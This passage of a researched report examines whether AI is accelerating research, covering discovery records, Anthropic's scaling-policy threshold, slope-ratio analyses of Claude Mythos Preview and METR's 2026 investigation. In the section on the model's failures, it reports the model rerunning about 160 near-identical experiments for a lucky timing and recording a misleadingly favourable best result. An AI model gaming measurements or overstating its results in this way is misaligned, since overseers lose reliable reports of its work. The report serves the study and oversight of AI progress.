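| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Anthropic's test of how many past bugs Claude's review would have caught |
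| Distribution of computing power | Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July |

Some of these are poor substitutes. The amount of text agents write about planning is weak evidence of their influence, since one short recommendation could determine whether a laboratory starts a major training run. Chan and colleagues would instead survey staff each time such a decision comes up. They would also track how often AI-generated work turns out to be defective, which a test on past bugs can't measure.

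Neither Anthropic's three September measurements nor OpenAI's post covers how researchers divide their time. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this with automatic time-tracking software, though they note the privacy concerns. The data would show how long people still spend on coding, reviewing and choosing experiments, which would help turn the share of work that is automated into an estimate of research speed.

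Another proposed metric is the yearly gain in software efficiency, which companies could calculate from training records that outsiders don't have. If AI were producing better methods faster, this gain should rise substantially and stay higher. More staff or more computing power for experiments could also raise it, so two other proposed metrics would be useful alongside it, the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Where such figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

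## Discovery records in mathematics, security and algorithms

Most figures that laboratories publish about their own research count activity, and outsiders can't check them. Discoveries are easier to verify, because software can check a formal proof and anyone can time a program that is said to set a speed record. If AI is making research faster, public lists of solved problems and broken records should eventually grow faster too, regardless of benchmark scores.

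In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this effect in every public data series they could find. They saw a sharp acceleration in software vulnerability reports, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in algorithm optimisation.

Cunningham and Rush count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of a known algorithm. They plotted each series over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, which they chose as a plausible time for AI's effects to become visible. This method is much simpler than Epoch AI's search for a breakpoint in the ECI, and they call their conclusions "very loose observations". AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the work but expect some mistakes remain.

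A change in slope reflects discoveries by AI alone and by people using AI, so it doesn't depend on anyone reporting AI's role correctly. But it also reflects everything else that changed in 2026.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The table compares reports for four software producers, with the 2026 counts scaled up to a full year in the fourth column:

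| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Share of 2026 reports credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1% |

The increase extends beyond these four. By early August, the US national vulnerability database had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025.

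AI's part in the increase is less clear. cURL had 21 reports not credited to AI in under six months, more than twice its total for 2025. Some people may have used AI without saying so, but companies may also have spent more on conventional searches because they feared attackers with AI.

The new reports may also be less important on average. In the sources that rate severity, the more serious categories generally grew more slowly. For cURL, 12 of the 15 reports credited to AI were low severity, compared with ten of the other 21. Minor flaws don't account for cURL's whole increase, though, because its reports above the lowest category rose from two to 14. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by 10% in one database in the first half of 2026, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%. That gap may still close, because attacks can come months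 or years after a report.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the field's main preprint archive in July 2026, up from 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so Cunningham and Rush also examined well-known lists of open problems.

Most of the lists are too short or too rarely updated to estimate a rate from. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems is more useful because it has 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025. In the seven and a half months after his last revision, three more problems were at least partly solved, two of them with AI. At the earlier rate, the expected number for that period would be about 1.2, and the probability of three or more would be about 11%. This fits METR's description of the lists as weak evidence of acceleration.

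A much longer list contains over 1,200 problems posed or popularised by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Solutions became more frequent in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI produced many of them. Cunningham and Rush can't explain the 2024 increase. They also had to date each solution by the year of the paper the list cites, although Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, warns against using its records to measure how quickly people solve problems.

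The evidence has grown since August. OpenAI released over 700 proofs in October, though a release like that records a long period of work under a single month. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he said he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups expressed "full confidence" in the code the next day.

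### Speed records that AI helped to break

For algorithms, Cunningham and Rush used seven series, two of which include contributions from AI. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that METR also used to compare AI agents with people. The other is a contest using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Contestants train a program to classify 94% of the test images correctly, and the fastest time on a single chip wins.

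METR counts five AI contributions to the NanoGPT record, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. The record barely moved between January and August 2025 but has improved regularly since September. Some contestants may have used AI without crediting it, so part of that recovery could be due to AI. However, progress was also fast in 2024, when contestants were mostly catching up with known methods, so it is hard to choose a normal rate for comparison.

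An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time on CIFAR-10 by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to about two. A later claim of 1.828 seconds, made with Claude Fable, has not been officially recognized, and it is unclear whether it exploits the rules. Neither improvement is unusually large compared with earlier ones in the contest.

The other five series show no acceleration either:

| Series | What it tracks | Record | Credited to AI |
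|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| Gurobi | Speed of commercial optimisation software | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a set of optimisation problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
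| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia text | No change since October 2023 | None |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Proven limit on how fast the work grows with matrix size | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

Some of these series could hardly have shown an effect by August. Gurobi's latest figure is from 2025, and the Hutter Prize record changes too rarely to have a meaningful slope. The two training contests and Stockfish are better evidence because people improve the contest records and the engine all the time.

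Cunningham and Rush had expected faster progress. In January 2026, researchers had reported new best results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computation. Steady progress counts against a large net acceleration in these contests, but doesn't rule out help from AI.

### Why security might differ from optimisation

One possible reason is money. In April, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. More spending of this kind would raise the number of reports even if models had stopped improving. Models may also suit some kinds of discovery better than others, because of how developers train them or because of the problems themselves.

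Secrecy could also explain some of the contrast. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. Laboratories may be making many such improvements without announcing them. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at developing frontier models, so outsiders may not have access to its full ability in this work.

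Cunningham and Rush also suggest that poor data could hide an acceleration in some fields. This seems more likely in mathematics, where even the year of a solution may be uncertain, than in the training contests, which time every record precisely.

### Biases in the record

Companies and researchers announce successes far more often than failures. In August, OpenAI published ten new mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. Calculating the model's success rate would also require knowing how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. If a company tries ten problems with one model and 1,000 with the next, it may announce far more results from the second even if the two are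 equally capable.

People also move their effort to problems that suit AI. A combinatorics question with a short, checkable answer may attract thousands of attempts, while a question that requires years of fieldwork attracts none. Discoveries in combinatorics then rise quickly, partly because people and computing power have moved there. Counting only the areas where AI has succeeded would exaggerate its effect on research as a whole.

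Models tend to solve the easy problems first, which can make a new model look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a model can solve 10% of 652 open problems. It solves those 65 within a few months and then can solve no more. If its successor can solve 12% of the original list, it adds only 13 solutions. The second model is better but produces 80% fewer discoveries. Adamczewski and Bloom, whose test of AI on Erdős problems appeared in September, note that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. Solving the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had studied extensively, was a much stronger achievement.

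### The same 68 problems for five models

That test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, removes several of these biases by fixing the problems in advance and reporting every result. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. It works without human help or internet access and gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

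A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247.

The budgets were not quite equal in practice. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. This let Astra spend over $540 on an attempt. Epoch AI corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. But Astra had planned its work around the larger budget and might have worked differently under the intended one.

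Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. This is a small difference, but repeated attempts show that Astra can solve both problems reliably. It succeeded in all six attempts at one and all four at the other, always for under $300. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so their failures don't show that they can't solve them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 30% chance of solving each problem, for example, it would still fail at both about half the time.

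The choice of problems also favours the newest model. People had been trying to solve Erdős problems with AI for over a year, so many of the problems that older models could solve were no longer open. The remaining ones were bound to be hard for those models.

The need for a formal proof affects the scores as well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a result that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore have the right idea but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

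### What a larger budget added

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software settings. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Two of the three additional solutions came in only one of three attempts, so the larger budget and the repeated attempts probably both helped. The other models didn't get these extra attempts, so Astra's total can't be compared with their zeros.

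All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. If Epoch AI had reported only the cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems, the total would have been about $1,600, and the same work would have looked about 140 times cheaper. OpenAI's $2,000 for ten results could be similarly misleading if it covers only the successful attempts.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Future models may learn these solutions during training. Epoch AI can still compare those models fairly with Astra by leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, but the list of usable problems will keep getting shorter.

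### Credit for an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. An agent noticed a string of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to one such gene. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic said that its staff had provided only the initial instructions and the laboratory work.

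Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

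Even if Anthropic is right about the training data, it is hard to say how much Claude added. If Mestre's group already knew about the system, Claude's search may only have made it public sooner. Mestre had also used Claude in his own research, so AI may have contributed to his findings too. In any of these cases, a list of discoveries would show one new enzyme system in September 2026.

Crediting the discovery to a particular model is even harder. Anthropic would need to repeat the search with an older version of Claude, using the same instructions and number of agents. The older model might also succeed, since 950 agents working for 21 hours add up to almost 20,000 hours of searching.

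A formal proof can settle whether a result is correct, but it's still hard to divide credit between the person and the model. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes both himself and Claude as essential to the work. He says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a step that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says Claude then worked out crucial details that he doesn't yet fully understand. Someone with less expertise might have got nowhere with the same model, and Alpöge might have needed far longer with an older one.

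## Claude Mythos Preview: testing whether one model rose above the trend

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, so the company has to determine how much AI contributes to that progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, and the company had to decide whether AI was the reason.

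### A threshold at twice the pace

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. One such risk is that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks), Anthropic gives two ways a model could cross the threshold for this risk. It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, which Anthropic describes as roughly two years of progress in one.

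Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each new model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Version 3.0 kept capability thresholds but dropped the name "safety levels", and put more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. Anthropic made a smaller update in April.

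The policy's definition, which Anthropic quotes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, counts costs within a factor of five as competitive. It also requires only that the acceleration "likely" relate to automation, so Anthropic doesn't need proof of the cause. In its June and July system cards, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a "sustained" doubling. The definition it quotes doesn't include the word "sustained", and a single unusually good model could not show a sustained change.

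Anthropic wants to isolate AI's contribution, so it uses the overall capability trend only as a first check. If the trend hasn't accelerated, Anthropic takes this as good evidence that AI hasn't caused an acceleration. If the trend has accelerated, Anthropic investigates why. The check can't detect AI assistance that only offsets the growing difficulty of research.

### The February case and METR's review

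In its February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used them. In May, METR published a review concluding that the report did not adequately support this argument.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Beyond the survey, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it.

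METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with indicators that would give earlier warning.

The April system card, published before METR's review, has a similar weakness. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. If the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who thought it could already do so might be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it followed up with respondents, as they had for the previous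 model, but it did not do so this time.

Anthropic's automated research tasks were no longer much help in judging whether a model could greatly speed up research. A model that failed them clearly couldn't, but on every task Claude Mythos Preview reached the level Anthropic expects from eight hours of skilled human work. It also passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that have one. Anthropic therefore added a test based on the trend across many benchmarks.

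### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

The test uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic combines Epoch AI's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from the public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. Relatively few results connect the two datasets, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

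To find out whether progress has sped up, Anthropic:

- takes each Claude model's best score across its settings;
- keeps only models that set a new company record;
- chooses a break date and fits a two-part line to the scores, with one slope before the date and another after it;
- divides the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic repeated this with the break at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio of the pace after the break to the pace before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. It was lowest with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and highest with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

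The date matters so much because a model's lead over the trend can amount to a few months of progress. In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model was about five months ahead of the earlier trend.

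If only one model follows the break, the ratio is:

slope ratio = 1 + d / (s × T)

Here d is the model's distance above the old line, s is the old slope and T is the time in years since the break. Over that time the old line rises by s × T, and the new model scores d points above it. Claude Mythos Preview came 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, so s × T is 2.3 points and the ratio is 1 + 5.8/2.3, or about 3.6. If the break is instead placed at Claude Opus 4.5, which came 134 days before Claude Mythos Preview, the same 5.8 points give a ratio of 2.2.

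These results differ from Anthropic's ratios because Anthropic used an earlier version of the data. Claude Opus 4.6 also comes after the earlier break and pulls the second line down. But the example has the same problem as the real test, because the ratio depends heavily on how recently the break occurred even though the distance above trend is fixed.

The release date has a similar effect. If Anthropic had announced the same model 30 days later, it would have been 4.7 points above the line, and the ratio from Claude Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4. Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing six months of progress in two months, or in three if full release took another month. The distance in months is therefore a better summary than the ratio when there is only one new model.

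### How uncertain the jump is

Most of the AECI's benchmarks are below Claude Mythos Preview's level, so they add little precision to its score. Anthropic estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, the resulting 95% interval extends about four points either way. If Claude Mythos Preview's interval is equally wide and the old trend line is exact, the model was 1.8 to 9.8 points above it, a lead of about one and a half to nearly nine months.

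The random selections all come from Anthropic's own collection of benchmarks, so they can't show what would happen with a very different collection. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It also tried leaving out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. In one part of the system card it describes the slope ratio as relatively stable, but in another it concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly between these tests. The evidence therefore supports some upward bend more strongly than it supports a doubling.

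Anthropic also checked whether every new record looks like an acceleration at first, by recalculating the index at each earlier release date using only the data available at the time. The test is sensible, but the system card doesn't report how large the earlier false bends were, so outsiders can't compare them with the one in April.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated but gave four reasons to think AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct was that it had traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave more information to outside reviewers. The claim leaves out any gains Anthropic could not identify, and people may forget how much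 routine programming an AI did for them.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute an acceleration to Claude Mythos Preview itself. Any AI that helped build it was an earlier model, and its own effect on research would appear only in its successors. This supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model but makes the test less useful, because by the time a slope ratio shows an acceleration caused by AI, the company is already using the models that caused it, and probably better ones.

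Anthropic's third reason was that faster researchers don't speed up the whole laboratory equally. It calculated that the fourfold productivity gain from its informal staff poll would less than double overall progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power, that power must be about 0.19. Other estimates give quite different results:

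| Source of the estimate | Power | Progress with 2× uplift | Progress with 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 40× |
| Todd | 0.39 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 6× |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.3× | 1.75× | 5.6× |

A fourfold uplift would leave Anthropic far below its threshold on its own estimate, and still below but much closer to it on Todd's and Greenblatt's. (The rough formula from Greenblatt that Kwa used gives a higher figure, about 2.1 times.) The poll is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic really means that it would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours' work in every hour. The poll offered fixed answer options and an example with an uplift of 1.25, which may have influenced the answers.

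The column for a twofold uplift is more relevant to how Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview. According to Todd, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers in February was that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. By Greenblatt's estimate, this would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast as with no AI, and the earlier trend already included some of that help. AI assistance could have contributed to the jump, but the productivity gain the researchers reported is too small to explain a ratio of 2 or more.

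Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Claude Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that this check was biased, because it looked only at the impressive claims and could not discover contributions that staff had overlooked.

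### Experience with the model

Anthropic relied most on its experience of using Claude Mythos Preview, not on any of these four reasons, when it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement based on talking with staff and observing their work.

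Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to support this judgement. In one, the model was trying to make a program faster and finished by running about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, hoping for a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, even though the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. In another, it correctly told a user that Anthropic's software interface accepts two user messages in a row, then confidently claimed the opposite. Only a test that the user asked for showed that the first answer was right.

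The results of an outside evaluation were more mixed. The model had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The evaluators estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with, test and implement those four. But the task had a clear goal and fast feedback, and the model still tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

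These examples are good evidence that the model can't replace a senior researcher. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because a tool with poor judgement can still save people a lot of time. Anthropic replies that doubling its pace would probably require either very broad abilities or an extreme advantage in some core area, and that it would expect to notice either one. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

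### More compute, favourable tests or chance

An unusually large training run could explain much of the jump without any acceleration in research. Todd points out that Claude Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Training it on the same amount of data would have taken about five times the compute.

The old trend already includes growing compute. At the industry's usual rate of fivefold a year, compute would grow 1.3-fold in the 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, so a fivefold increase would bring it to 3.8 times the expected level. That extra compute would add about 5 to 9 points, based on the two calibrations from the estimates of software efficiency and assuming that AECI points behave like points on Epoch AI's index. Compute alone could therefore account for nearly all of the 5.8 points, or even for a larger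 gain.

The size of the training run is uncertain, however. Greenblatt guessed that it took about 10^27 calculations, which would be close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest models. If so, Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors in compute after a period of training smaller models. A larger model is also consistent with Anthropic's account of human research advances, since both could have contributed.

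Claude Opus 4.7 provides some evidence that size contributed to Claude Mythos Preview's jump. It came out nine days later, belongs to Anthropic's smaller Opus class and was only 1.0 point above the old line, or less than a month ahead. If the jump had come mainly from better methods that worked for every model, Claude Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But the two models may have been trained at different times, so a new method could have come too late for Claude Opus 4.7. Nine days is also far too short for Claude Mythos Preview's help with research to show up.

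Internal tests may favour the developer's own model if staff design them around skills they are trying to improve. This could raise every Claude model's score without bending the trend. To create a bend, the tests would have to favour Claude Mythos Preview more than its predecessors. Anthropic's research tasks show how much this could depend on the tests chosen:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
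|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code for AI chips | 190× | 399× | 372× |
| Speed-up of training code | 34× | 52× | 51× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.78 |
| Score for training a simulated four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| Difficult compiler tests passed | 66% | 77% | 70% |

Claude Opus 4.7 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on the first three tasks, so an index built only from those tasks would show little difference between the two models. On the last two tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was closer to Claude Opus 4.6. Results also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up on the chip task with an experimental harness, higher than Claude Mythos Preview's result with the standard one.

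Chance could still explain the gap, because a single score determines the second slope whenever the break is at Claude Opus 4.6. But it explains the whole 5.8 points less well, since a gap that large would lie outside an interval of four points either way. The gap more likely reflects both a real gain from a larger model and some luck in the measurement or the timing.

### On trend by Epoch AI's index

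Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's index and put Claude Mythos Preview at about 161, close to the trend for the whole industry. Gary Marcus also argued that the model was near trend on that index. The highest score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate it would have reached 160 by 7 April 2026, so a score of 161 would be only slightly ahead.

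At first, Todd presented this as a conflict between two indices. He suggested that Anthropic's version probably contains more programming and agentic tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. He gave more weight to Anthropic's because programming and agentic skills matter more for speeding up AI research. A reader replied that the two results use the same data, since Naam had converted the AECI scores to compare Claude with models from OpenAI and Google. Naam's result is therefore not an independent measurement.

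The analyses differ mainly in that Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while Naam compared it with the best model from any company. If Anthropic had been behind other companies, the model could be well above the Claude trend and still near the industry trend. Epoch AI's data support this explanation, because no Claude model set a record between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

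Catching up explains the model's position, but not how Anthropic caught up. The company could have used more compute, adopted methods its competitors already had, or used AI to make its researchers faster. A laboratory that started behind and sped up its own research would also look on trend at first in Naam's comparison. His result is good evidence against a sudden acceleration across the industry, but weak evidence about Anthropic's threshold, which depends on what caused any change of pace.

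Todd also reported an error in Anthropic's scale. The company had apparently given a score of 130 to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made its other scores too high. Correcting this would bring Naam's estimate even closer to the trend. It would not change the slope ratio, because adding the same number to every score leaves both slopes unchanged and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor. By July, Anthropic's chart used the original June 2024 model.

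### What later models added

A second model above the old line would make chance a less likely explanation, and its height would help to show whether the faster pace had continued. Anthropic published these estimates over the following months:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks used | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | – | 11 | Above |
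| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | 11 | On trend |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | 11 | On trend |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 | Above |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 | Above |

The first three scores come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic used fewer than the 25 benchmarks it had used for earlier launches. The last two come from July. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds new data, so small differences between the two groups mean little. In the first group, Claude Mythos Preview scores 4.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The earlier distances from the trend line imply a lead of about 4.5 points, so changing the benchmarks barely affected the gap between these two models.

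Claude Mythos 5 was the first model to set a new record after Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in June that it was modestly more capable than its predecessor and about as far above the old trend. The company took this as a sign that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. If the old rate had resumed from a higher level, the record would have risen by about 2.3 points in the 63 days between the models. At 28.8 points a year, the lower of Anthropic's two faster rates, it would have risen by 5.0.

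Subtracting the scores in the table gives a gain of 3.0 points, which is closer to the old rate. But the two scores come from different calculations, and one of them has an uncertainty of four points, which is more than the 2.7-point difference between the two predictions. The June result makes a rate of 67 points a year very unlikely, since that would have added almost 12 points, but it doesn't rule out a more moderate acceleration.

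Claude Opus 5, released in July, was the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic considered it statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5 and saw no further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive. If Opus models are still smaller than Mythos models, size alone is less likely to explain the jump, because a smaller model showed similar gains within four months. Anthropic could also have made the new Opus model larger or trained it on outputs from a Mythos model.

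Models with almost the same index score can still perform differently on individual tests. Anthropic introduced a harder version of its training-code task that starts from code people have already optimised. Claude Opus 5 made this code 14.2 times as fast, and Claude Mythos 5 made it 8.4 times as fast. On the original version, both models sped up the code by nearly 70 times. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on forecasting and the compiler task, so its advantage didn't extend to all research work.

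None of the three Opus models changed the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that advance its frontier. It treated Claude Opus 5 as a non-frontier model, although its estimated score was the highest yet. Leaving out weaker releases makes sense for measuring how fast the best model improves, but it means Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could not count against the April jump, however close to the old trend they were. Including Claude Opus 5 would have flattened the recent slope, since it added only 0.8 points in the 45 days after Claude Mythos 5.

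For its July decision, Anthropic also used internal measures of productivity, AI use and research output, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. These measures showed a meaningful acceleration, mainly in engineering, but no sustained doubling and no sudden change when staff began using Claude Opus 5. Calculations based on released models also leave out stronger models already in use inside a company. When METR's investigation later in the year included unreleased models, the ratio was 1.9, and this time the threshold counted as met.

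## METR's investigation of Anthropic's pace in 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. In a report published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

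Earlier analysts had little more than test scores, but METR could also look at the resources behind them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and past efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also had staff surveys, counts of code, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It conducted about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, on a fixed range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

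Anthropic withheld a few relevant items. Two of its researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and commenting on METR's work. METR believes these two know the most about measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research, but relying on them made the investigation less independent. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

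### The measured ratio and METR's judgement

METR's main published measurement is a slope ratio on the AECI, the same kind of calculation Anthropic made in April. METR put the break in October 2025 and found that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in about 23 months at the old rate (18 to 34 months). The whole interval is well above 1, which is good evidence that progress accelerated. But the interval includes 2, so this measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached its safety policy's threshold of a doubled pace.

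METR's conclusion that the pace has doubled is a judgement about how fast Anthropic was progressing in October 2026, whereas the ratio of 1.9 is an average over the previous year. It also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the statistical interval. Most METR staff on the project accept the conclusion, but some disagreement remains, according to the German translation of the report's opening in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising because research gets harder over time and progress depends heavily on growing compute.

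Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the AECI analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version gave a ratio of around 2, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or one way of fitting the line. However, a bias in all of Anthropic's scores would affect every version.

### Three unreleased models

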